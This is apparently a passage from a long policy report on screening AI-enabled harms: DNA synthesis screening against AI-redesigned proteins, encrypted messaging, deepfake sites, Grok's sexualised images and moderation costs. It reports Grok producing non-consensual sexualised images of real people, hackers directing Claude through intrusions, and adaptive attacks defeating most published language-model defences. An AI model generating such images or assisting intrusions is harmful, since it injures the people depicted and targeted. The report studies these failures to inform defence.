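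Most DNA companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to both checks, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. Membership is voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening back to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus and private companies took the first steps to prevent misuse.

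### Can AI disguise a dangerous protein?

The software mostly looks for similarity to known sequences, so it can miss new ones. The hash matching that platforms use for abuse images has the same weakness. A protein sometimes keeps its function after many of its amino acids have changed, as a sentence can keep its meaning when reworded. AI design tools are good at making such changes, so researchers at Microsoft named their test of the problem the Paraphrase Project.

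Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The team included people from the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies and several makers of screening software. They used freely available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern on a computer, then ran these versions through four screening tools.

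The tools could not reliably detect the altered versions. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* says that thousands went undetected. The team then worked with the software makers on patches. In a second trial, the patched tools caught an average of 97% of the versions that computer predictions rated most likely to work, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

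The 97% is the share of a selected group of designs that screening caught. Nobody made these proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. If most would have failed in a laboratory, the 3% that screening missed included fewer real threats than it seems. On the other hand, some designs that the computer rated as unlikely to work might have worked.

This uncertainty also hinders anyone who wants to misuse the tools. A person who can't tell which design works has to order several, and each order is another chance to get caught. If the software missed each design independently with a probability of 3%, it would miss both of two designs about once in 1,100 attempts. Real misses are probably not independent, because a weakness that lets one version through may let similar ones through, so the true protection is smaller.

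A later laboratory study tested the same kind of redesign on harmless proteins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as reassuring, since the AI tools tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and differ enough from the originals to get past updated software. The result applies only to those tools and proteins, and design tools are improving quickly.

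If future tools can design working proteins that barely resemble anything in nature, software that looks for resemblance will fail. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) proposes that screeners instead predict what a protein does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. The proposal relies on physical and chemical constraints that working proteins must obey and that a model can learn. Wittmann and colleagues say that early work on such systems has begun but none is ready for use on real orders.

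Google DeepMind has tried another approach, a watermark for AI-generated proteins. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes the prototype, SynthID Bio, which marks a protein without degrading its function. A DNA company that found the mark would know which tool designed the protein. But as with pictures, the watermark helps only if the design tool adds it.

### Where orders escape the screen

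Patched software can't help if a supplier doesn't use it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or DNA-printing machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These are goals rather than measurements, but Sentinel Bio would not have set them if nearly every company already screened this well.

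Counting companies could also misrepresent coverage. If ten suppliers took 95% of all orders and 40 small ones took the rest, screening by the ten largest would cover nearly all legitimate trade but only a fifth of the companies. An attacker needs just one supplier, possibly a small one. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies and disclosures to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

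Somebody could also try to evade screening by splitting an order for a design among several companies so that none of them sees the whole. Wittmann and colleagues tested part of this problem in July 2026 by cutting 5,505 dangerous sequences, nearly all AI-redesigned, into fragments and checking whether the four patched tools still recognised them. Two tools did about as well as they had on whole sequences. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous fragments and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

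Wittmann and colleagues conclude that even a determined adversary who both redesigns and splits a sequence is likely to be flagged. This is encouraging, but the test was easier than real screening in two ways. It mostly used designs that at least three of the four tools had already flagged when intact, and it gave each tool all the fragments of a sequence in one order. It therefore shows that splitting a recognisable design doesn't reliably hide it from a good tool, but not what happens when different companies each receive a part and don't share information about their orders.

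False alarms are another weakness. Transformer reports that typical screening produces many of them and that people then have to review the orders. If a company receives 10,000 orders a week, its software flags 2% of them, and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 100 hours a week, or two or three full-time employees. A social network that flagged 2% of 100 million daily posts and spent half an hour reviewing each one would need 125,000 people working eight hours a day.

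Nearly all the flagged customers will be innocent. If one of the company's 520,000 orders in a year came from a would-be attacker, and the software flagged it along with about 10,400 others, only about 0.01% of the flagged orders would be malicious. A social network that deleted posts with that precision would be useless, but the DNA company can tolerate it because a flag leads to a question, and a legitimate customer can answer it and still get the DNA. The burden falls mostly on laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, for much the same reason that filters for drug sales catch safety advice about drugs.

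Some laboratories print DNA on site with a benchtop synthesiser instead of ordering it, so no supplier sees the sequence, and it goes unscreened unless the machine checks it. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free, automated screening software that can run with such machines and keeps customers' designs private. Its developers expect advances in protein design to weaken screening gradually, but they think it may prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for many years.

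### What the law requires in late 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening. It came 15 months after the deadline set by an executive order, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the security organisation NTI. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

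An approved supplier must send all but the shortest orders through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Previously, suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance (CITI Program, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, 2026). A new benchtop machine will have to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

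A university that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to seek a federal grant, so the policy will protect against attackers without federal funding mainly if suppliers decide to screen all their customers.

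*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports similar assessments that several biosecurity experts gave to *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped that companies would extend the checks to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange machines already in laboratories, but doesn't require them to.

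Congress could close the gap. NTI wants it to merge two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law that covers every supplier, whether or not the buyer has federal funding. California has considered its own bill, AB 1864, but The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that a patchwork of state rules would be easy to get around.

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act on 16 December 2025. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* says it would introduce common EU rules on screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines. National rules currently differ or don't exist, according to the text of the proposal published by the Council of the EU. In June 2026, ministers agreed a position on a companion directive that covers genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs, according to ESWI's *EU Ministers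 agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* (2026). That agreement doesn't bring the screening rules into force.

An EU advisory committee recommends going further than checking customers, by treating these products much like the chemicals used to make illegal drugs and licensing the people who may receive them (EESC, 2026). Software can check whether a buyer has permission with far fewer errors than it makes when flagging suspicious orders. Licensing would also add paperwork for every laboratory that needs the products.

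Since October 2024, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) has set out what the government expects from suppliers, users and owners of benchtop machines, but it doesn't compel companies to screen. In August 2026, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported that ministers were considering new legislation. The legislation might require laboratories to screen customers and orders for synthetic genetic material, according to Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026). The government does not appear to have passed such a law by early December.

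Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep access to the US market, even without an international agreement. That incentive is weaker for a supplier that sells nothing to Americans.

### A DNA company and a social network

The table compares the two kinds of gatekeeper.

| Feature | DNA company | Social network |
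|---|---|---|
| Number of services | Far fewer than there are customers, but more than a handful | A few very large ones and many small ones |
| Who is asking | A paying customer with a delivery address | Often an account under any name |
| Time before harm | Days, while nothing physical exists | Minutes, once the post is public |
| Result of a false alarm | A question and a delay | A removed post, often with no human contact |
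| Result of one miss | Usually nothing, possibly a catastrophe | Usually limited harm |
| Way around the screen | Another supplier, a benchtop machine, other laboratory methods | Another platform, a private message |

The number of suppliers helps screening less than people often assume. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), which supports mandatory screening, describes the market as competitive and fragmented in response to the worry that large companies would use regulation to drive out small ones. But regulators have more suppliers to check in a fragmented market, which makes universal screening harder to enforce.

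The more important difference is that refusing an order stops the harm before anyone is exposed, so the share of exposure still to come in the formula for harm averted is 100%. Suppose 80% of dangerous orders went to companies that screen and the software caught 90% of those, percentages borrowed from Sentinel Bio's targets. With the same 30% displacement as in the earlier example, screening would avert about 50% of the harm (0.8 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.7), compared with 15% for the platform.

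The 30% could be far too low, because a refused customer may try another company, and a determined one may try many. Reporting a flagged order to the FBI helps by making the second attempt riskier than the first. A banned advertiser who opens a new Facebook account usually faces no comparable risk.

DNA companies also have a stronger incentive to screen than advertising platforms do. A DNA company earns little from a dangerous order and could be ruined by its consequences, while Meta earned billions from suspicious adverts. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes an open letter for mandatory screening, signed in June 2026 by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The manufacturers also have a commercial reason to support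 a mandate, since a company that screens has to compete with those that avoid the expense.

Regulators can also measure recall more easily here than on a social network. NIST can send test orders with known contents to a supplier and count how many get through, as the new US policy directs. Outsiders will still see less of this screening than they see of platforms' moderation, because detailed results could help an attacker. Wittmann and colleagues withheld their data for this reason, and other researchers must apply for access.

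A test of this kind measures whether the software recognises a sequence, but not how many attacks screening prevents. Attempts are so rare that no before-and-after comparison could show an effect, and a single successful attack could matter more than all the failed ones. Gronvall also notes that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, so even perfect screening by every supplier would leave other routes open. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against both natural and man-made pandemics.

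## Where does filtering break down?

Filtering fails when no gatekeeper sees the harmful material, or when the one that sees it doesn't want to stop it. The worst measured case is Grok on X, where the same company ran the platform and the image generator. Even a willing gatekeeper with good software becomes less effective if offenders can see its decisions and try again.

### Harm that nobody has to publish

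On 1 January 2025, a US soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. The answers went straight from OpenAI's servers to his screen, so only OpenAI could have refused or raised the alarm. If he had run an open-weight model on his own computer, nobody could have done either. He still needed a vehicle and materials, but the companies that supply those see only an ordinary purchase.

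Online safety laws mostly cover services on which users can reach each other. The law firm Katten, writing after the Grok scandal began, noted that Britain's Online Safety Act left out chatbots that talk only to their own user, don't search multiple websites and can't generate pornography. Nobody has a good estimate of how much harm private advice causes. AI companies hold the conversations, and even with a complete log, researchers couldn't tell what the user did next or could have learned from a search engine.

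Phone carriers don't listen to calls, so they don't screen them for cloned voices. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Carriers can check where a call comes from. In the United States, the carrier that originates a call attaches a signed statement of how sure it is that the customer may use the number displayed. Lingo Telecom gave the fake Biden calls the highest rating, although they displayed somebody else's number, and later paid a $1 million penalty. Like a C2PA record, the signature identifies who made the statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. Carriers can also notice a customer who makes thousands of short calls, but this doesn't help them detect a fraudster who calls a single victim.

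Banks can check a payment without knowing whether the fraudster used AI. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. The banks could not see the video, but they could see the 15 transfers to five accounts. A bank can compare the payee's name with the account, notice that a payment is unusual for the customer, and hold it while someone asks questions. These checks often fail when the victim believes the fraudster and tells the bank that everything is fine.

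In its preliminary findings against Meta, the European Commission suggested that the company share signals about suspected scams with banks. If a bank knew which accounts a scam advert was directing money to, it could stop payments from people who had clicked on the advert before Meta removed it.

Even fewer outside parties can screen intrusions by AI agents. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to do most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic could detect the campaign because Claude ran on its servers. If a model runs elsewhere, the main screen is each victim's own security system, which can't detect the attacks on other victims.

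### Messages the service cannot read

WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the recipient's phone has the key to unscramble it. The company carries the message but can't read it, so its servers can't check pictures against a list of known abuse images.

NCMEC's figures give a rough idea of how much encryption can reduce detection. Companies reported about 36 million incidents in 2023 and 29 million in 2024, and Meta, which had begun encrypting Messenger by default in December 2023, accounted for most of the fall. Other changes at Meta may have contributed, but a fall of this size is hard to explain without encryption. Incidents also vary greatly in seriousness, so the fall doesn't show how many serious crimes went undetected.

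One proposal is to move the check onto the phone, before encryption:

1. The phone computes a perceptual hash of a picture that the user is about to send or upload.
2. It compares the hash with a list of known abuse images, stored on the phone in a form the user can't read.
3. If there is a match, the phone blocks the picture, warns the user or alerts the company.

Apple announced a version of this in August 2021 for photos people uploaded to iCloud. To limit false accusations, Apple's staff would have seen an account's pictures only after about 30 matches. Within weeks, researchers had produced harmless pictures whose hashes matched those of other pictures. Apple postponed the plan, then dropped it in December 2022.

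A strict threshold can reduce false matches. The more serious objection is that the same software can search for anything put on its list. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), 14 security researchers argued that scanning on the device would give governments a way to search private material that people had never shared. Apple responded that it would use only hashes supplied by child safety organisations in at least two countries. This would stop one organisation from secretly adding political pictures, but it would not stop a government from changing the law and ordering Apple to use the government's own list.

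*Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, the 2022 study discussed earlier, measured one form of this risk. It showed that somebody who controlled 5% of the list could use people's phones to watch a chosen place, detecting more than 40% of the pictures taken there. In most of its tests, systems that were better at recognising altered abuse images were also better at this kind of surveillance.

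Supporters of scanning can reply that a child whose abuse is on film has a right to privacy too, and that a match reveals nothing about the rest of someone's messages. This is a strong argument for scanning against a narrow list of confirmed images, but a weaker one for using classifiers to look for new images, because their mistakes would expose innocent family photographs to strangers. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that could have forced encrypted services to scan. In November 2025, EU governments agreed on a position without compulsory scanning.

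Services can also use the information that encryption leaves visible. WhatsApp can see profile pictures, group names, who reports whom and how fast an account sends messages. It says it bans more than 300,000 accounts a month on suspicion of sharing child abuse material. When a user reports a chat, the app sends the most recent messages to WhatsApp, whose staff can read them.

User reports work well when the person receiving the message is the victim, as with a scam or an unwanted sexual picture, but badly when everyone in the chat wants the material. In a survey of 13 online services that Pfefferkorn published in 2022, the companies considered user reports the most useful way to find most kinds of abuse, but preferred automated scanning for child abuse images. Reports also work badly for intimate deepfakes that colleagues share in a private group, because the woman depicted isn't in the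 group to report them.

### Services that will not screen

Telegram could screen its group chats, because it doesn't encrypt them end to end. Even so, South Korean journalists reported in August 2024 that a Telegram channel with about 220,000 members was turning photographs of women into fake nudes. On services like this, and on sites that exist to share such pictures, filtering fails because the operators are unwilling to do it.

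Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (*Targeted and Ignored*, 2026) searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to such material, including about one in six of the women. These links include pages that advertise a nudify tool beside a politician's biography, and search results whose content may have disappeared or never existed. Eight women, about 3% of the women in the Parliament, and no men appeared in manipulated images that were still online.

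The audit by Shultz and colleagues shows that small, often offshore sites, where the EU's strongest duties don't apply, keep hosting these pictures while the rules for large platforms are in force. They conclude that most of the harm occurs on such sites, but the audit can't establish this because they didn't search the large platforms for comparison.

Small sites also differ in how far a law can reach them. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes three that host intimate deepfakes. "Website A", which the paper doesn't name, has no procedure for removing pictures, and its records point to Belize. "Website B" removes material on request and keeps a list of more than 700 people and publishers who have asked it to. The third, 4chan, accepts requests, but its posts disappear within days, often before anyone could act on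 a request.

Search engines can still limit traffic to sites that refuse to co-operate. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites 6,000 Google searches that the researcher Genevieve Oh ran on 100 public figures. When she combined a name with the word "deepfake", a deepfake pornography site appeared on the first page 99.69% of the time. People who type those words are often looking for such a site, so the figure doesn't measure how many find one by accident. But it suggests that Google could make these sites much harder to find.

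If a site won't screen, its suppliers can shut it down. MrDeepfakes grew out of an earlier ban, opening a week after Reddit closed its deepfakes forum in 2018. When it lost its service provider and closed in May 2025, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured what happened on the other three sites. They used activity in each site's other pornographic sections to forecast how busy its deepfake section would have been if MrDeepfakes had stayed open, then compared the forecast with actual posting over the next 23 weeks.

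| Section | What they counted | Average weekly difference from forecast | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | Probably |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | Yes |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | Yes |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | Yes |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | Yes |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | No |
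| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | No |

About 86% of the sampled 4chan threads began with a request for a sexual deepfake, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the passage of the Take It Down Act a week earlier mainly moved activity to other sites.

Migration alone is not a good explanation for increases this large. MrDeepfakes collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. If all its users had moved to Website A and posted at the same rate, they would account for less than a fifth of the extra 737 posts. MrDeepfakes may have been busier in its last year, but Website A's growth began in mid-March, seven weeks before the closure. Better AI tools could have caused much of the rise, and the forecasts wouldn't account for this because they are based on sections devoted to ordinary pornography. The study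 is good evidence that the closure and the new law did not suppress posting on these sites, but weaker evidence about where MrDeepfakes' users went. It also ended in September 2025, before platforms had to honour removal requests.

Counting posts also doesn't show how much of the audience is lost. Suppose a site closes, and 90% of its contributors but only 40% of its viewers find a new one. Posting falls by 10%, but the number of people who see the pictures falls by 60%.

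Studies of other bans suggest that such losses are common. After Reddit banned several communities in 2015, about 20% of the profiles involved became inactive, according to research cited in *Reddit Rehab* (2025). In another study, described in *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024), people who moved to other platforms became drastically less active there. Sites that take in banned users also tend to attract smaller or more fragmented audiences, according to earlier work reviewed in *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (2024).

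People who move to a new site after a ban may become more extreme. Horta Ribeiro and others found in 2021 that two banned Reddit communities had fewer posts and newcomers on their new sites, but members of one became more hostile. Researchers can also mistake talk about moving for actual moves. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) examined posts about migration on Voat, a Reddit rival, and warns that such talk, activity on the new site and reactions to the ban can change in different ways.

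These bans mostly concerned hateful or political communities, which depend on having people to argue with. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate needs only one stranger willing to make it, so displacement may be worse for deepfakes. Nobody appears to have measured how many viewers the deepfake trade lost when MrDeepfakes closed, though that figure would matter most for the victims on the site.

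### When the platform makes the picture

Grok has a public account on X that any user can address. After xAI added image editing in December 2025, a user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her, and Grok would post the edited image in the same conversation. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that making a deepfake and distributing it had previously been separate steps.

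Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. At that rate, Grok posted 43,000 such images about every five hours. MrDeepfakes hosted the same number of videos at its peak in 2023, though a video takes more work to make than a picture.

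The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualised images over 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. The second figure is based on 101 images in a sample of 20,000, so from sampling error alone the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so its total may include pictures of people who don't exist. CCDH also counted images of people in swimwear as sexualised. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle, writing in December, describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material and the figure as a minimum, but CCDH's method doesn't support either claim.

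On 8 or 9 January, X first limited the public account's image tools to paying subscribers. Payment details could in theory help identify offenders, but the deepfake expert Henry Ajder told Fortune (2026) that this was unconvincing because people can use false information and temporary payment methods. On 14 January, X said that the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

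The new limits greatly reduced the number of sexualised images appearing in public. Fontana and colleagues collected a roughly random sample of Grok's public conversations from 19 February to 27 March. Of the 50,041 conversations with an image they could analyse, 1,526, or about 3%, contained a sexualised picture that a user had explicitly requested. This measure is narrower than those used in January, which accounts for part of the fall from 41% or 65%. The 3% may also be too low. A model flagged suspicious conversations for a person to check, but the validation figures imply that the model missed about one case in the 100 unflagged conversations that people reviewed. If 1% of all unflagged conversations were missed cases, the true share would be about 4%.

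X had mainly restricted what Grok would post in public, so users could still make a picture in its private chat and share it elsewhere. Nine Reuters reporters tested the chat with clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and often said that the person did not consent. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests for sexualized images in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests.

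Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that removing posts and punishing users doesn't address the main problem when the platform itself makes the picture. It is right that X should have acted first at the point where the pictures were generated. X and xAI had the original photograph, the request and the finished picture before anyone else saw it, which is more than a platform knows about an ordinary upload. The open model that Fontana and colleagues used to flag conversations would have caught perhaps three-quarters of the cases, while wrongly refusing about 2% of harmless image requests. Most companies would accept that trade-off to prevent sexual abuse on this scale.

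But removal still mattered for pictures that Grok had already posted. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that some pictures remained available at their direct web addresses after the posts were gone. X also has to deal with pictures that people make in Grok's private chat or with other generators and then upload. A better refusal system would have left X with far fewer pictures to find, but it would still have had to find the rest.

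X also had little commercial reason to hurry. Its head of product announced on 6 January that the platform had just had its highest engagement ever, though he didn't mention the images. When a platform benefits from the harm, someone with power over it has to act. Apple and Google could have removed X and Grok from their app stores, as they had with smaller nudify apps, but by late January they had removed neither.

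Regulators acted quickly at first. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, two days before X's stricter limits. The European Commission followed on 26 January with an investigation into whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The timing suggests that the threat of action and public outrage helped change X's behaviour.

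Neither case had produced a ruling by the latest updates. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, says the regulator has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and is still gathering evidence. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The Commission's case was still open on 3 December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of the three annual risk reports X has filed under the Act mentions Grok. One rated the spread of CSAM on X as a "low risk item". A system that relies on platforms to describe their own risks works badly when they can leave out their own AI generators.

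### Offenders who try again

Tests of filters normally use a fixed set of examples made by people who weren't responding to the filter. In real use, offenders can see whether a post goes up, change it and try again. Suppose a filter catches 90% of scam adverts in a test. A fraudster has a 10% chance of getting a single advert through, but a 65% chance of getting at least one through after submitting ten different versions (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This assumes that the attempts are independent. The chance is higher if the fraudster learns from each refusal, and lower if the versions all share the same giveaway.

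Fraudsters also adapt to the filter by copying the adverts that get past it and abandoning the rest, so the adverts they submit next month are harder to catch than those in the test. The filter would still score 90% on the old examples while missing most of the new ones. The "humanizer" services described earlier had a similar effect on GPTZero.

The clearest experimental evidence comes from safeguards inside AI systems. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and others tested 12 published defences for language models. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences. When attackers could adapt to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. These attackers were skilled researchers with plenty of computing power, so ordinary fraudsters would probably do worse. But the results show that a good score on a fixed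 test proves little about how well a defence will withstand attackers who adapt to it.

Gatekeepers can respond by raising the cost of failed attempts and blocking successful ones sooner. In the example, a fraudster fails nine times on average before succeeding. If each failure loses an account worth $50, a success costs $450. An advert that earns $100 a day is then very profitable if the platform takes 30 days to recognise the new version, but loses money if the platform updates its filter within two days. If replacement accounts are free, the advert makes a profit even when it runs for only two days.

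Account penalties can be especially effective when a few people do most of the damage. The 1,526 Grok cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed came from 839 users, and nine of those users accounted for a fifth of the cases. If X had caught every case and permanently banned each user after the first, it would have prevented 687 cases, or 45%. Even if X had caught only half of the requests from those nine users, they would have produced about 18 cases between them before losing their accounts, instead of about 310. These estimates assume that banned users don't return under new names, so identity checks matter more as offenders become more persistent.

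In its preliminary findings, the European Commission said Meta had failed to introduce or adjust measures against fake accounts that post scam adverts in bulk, even though the risk had stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual risk reports.

A platform can also slow offenders down by not explaining exactly what its filter detected. But honest users need an explanation to contest a mistake. The Digital Services Act generally requires platforms to give reasons for restricting a post, with an exception for deceptive commercial material posted in bulk. That exception keeps many spammers from learning why their posts were restricted, but they can still tell when a post has been restricted.

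## What does screening cost, and who pays?

Checking uploads against a list of known abuse images costs a service with 700,000 British users between £33,000 and £150,000 a year, according to the UK regulator Ofcom. Looking for new material can cost far more, because people have to check what the software flags. Platforms pay for the software and the reviewers, and the public pays for the police who follow up reports. Much of the harm from mistakes falls on users.

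### Checking for known images

Ofcom had to consider whether its rules under the Online Safety Act were worth their cost. Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) divides the cost of hash matching for CSAM into four parts:

- **Building the system.** An engineer needs between two and 18 months, and other staff, such as lawyers and product managers, need as long again.
- **Maintaining it.** Ofcom assumes that this costs a quarter of the building cost every year.
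- **Software, hardware and hash lists.** These start at £1,000 a year and rise to £1 million for a service that reaches the whole UK population.
- **Reviewing and reporting matches.** This depends on how much the system finds.

For the last part, Ofcom used data from services that already do hash matching. One high-risk service made about 4 reports per 10,000 users a year, and another employed about one moderator for every 500 UK reports. A high-risk service with 700,000 users would therefore make about 311 reports a year and need 0.7 of a full-time moderator.

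| | File-sharing service, 70,000 UK users | High-risk service, 700,000 UK users | Medium-risk service, 7 million UK users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building cost | £17,000–£339,000 | £17,000–£339,000 | £17,000–£339,000 |
| Running cost per year | £8,000–£91,000 | £33,000–£150,000 | £118,000–£224,000 |
| Running cost per user per year | 11p–£1.30 | 5p–21p | 2p–3p |

The last row is calculated from the one above it. Google objected that Ofcom couldn't produce reliable figures without looking at individual companies, and other firms said the estimates were too low. But the moderation costs that two companies gave Ofcom broadly matched its model.

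### Checking what the software flags

The estimates above don't cover classifiers that look for new images. On 16 November 2026, Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) recommended that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified abuse images. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that this applies to large platforms and only to what users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

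Suppose a service receives 10 million uploads a day, its classifier has a false positive rate of 0.1%, and a reviewer spends one minute on each flag. The classifier would wrongly flag about 10,000 uploads a day, which would take about 167 hours to review, or about 21 people working eight hours each. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag about 100,000 uploads, which would take about 1,667 hours, or about 208 people. Reviewing the correctly flagged uploads would take additional time.

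Ofcom puts the cost of a moderator at £20 to £39 an hour, so a one-minute review costs between 33p and 65p. Reviewing the false flags alone would cost £1.2 million to £2.4 million a year at the lower error rate, and ten times as much at the higher one.

The cost of finding each harmful upload also depends on how rare such uploads are. The next table assumes that the classifier catches 90% of them and that moderators cost £20 an hour.

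| Harmful uploads per day | Review cost per harmful upload found, 0.1% false positives | Review cost per harmful upload found, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 70p | £4 |
| 100 | £37 | £371 |

Most people would think £371 is a reasonable price for finding a new picture of a child being abused, but no platform would pay that much to find a spam comment.

A service can save money by reviewing only some flags. In its *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026), Ofcom asks services to decide on an "appropriate proportion" of hash matches for intimate images to review. Partial review makes sense for hash matching, where false matches should be rare, but would be dangerous for a classifier whose flags are mostly wrong.

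Large platforms employ thousands of reviewers. In its first report under the Digital Services Act, in 2023, TikTok said it had 6,125 people moderating content in the EU. At Ofcom's lower figure of £38,430 a year per moderator, they would cost about £235 million a year. The actual cost may be lower, since platforms often hire moderators through contractors in low-wage countries.

### Replacing reviewers with AI

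AI review is much cheaper than human review. In 2025, researchers at the advertising technology company Zefr compared human reviewers with several AI models on 1,500 videos. The human reviewers cost nearly 40 times as much as the cheapest model but were more accurate than any model. Models have improved a great deal since then.

Meta has gone furthest in replacing human reviewers with AI. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, says that AI has taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, and that this could save Meta billions of dollars a year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, also gives the 50% figure. The headline's 90% comes from the Financial Times' sources, who said that human review could fall by more than 90% for some types of content, which is not the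 same as replacing 90% of the staff.

Meta argues that AI is better as well as cheaper. In March 2026, Meta (2026) reported that in early tests its new systems:

- caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, while making over 60% fewer mistakes
- stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught
- helped to cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%
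- cut views of adverts containing scams and other serious violations by 7%

Meta did not disclose how many posts it tested, the error rates before and after, what either method costs or how many reviewers it employs. Without the error rates, a 60% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%. Over a million decisions, the larger fall would prevent 60,000 mistakes and the smaller one 6,000. The scale of the 5,000 scam attempts is also hard to judge. Meta removed more than 159 million scam adverts in 2025, or about 436,000 a day, but the 5,000 were attempts to steal people's login details, which can do more damage than an advert.

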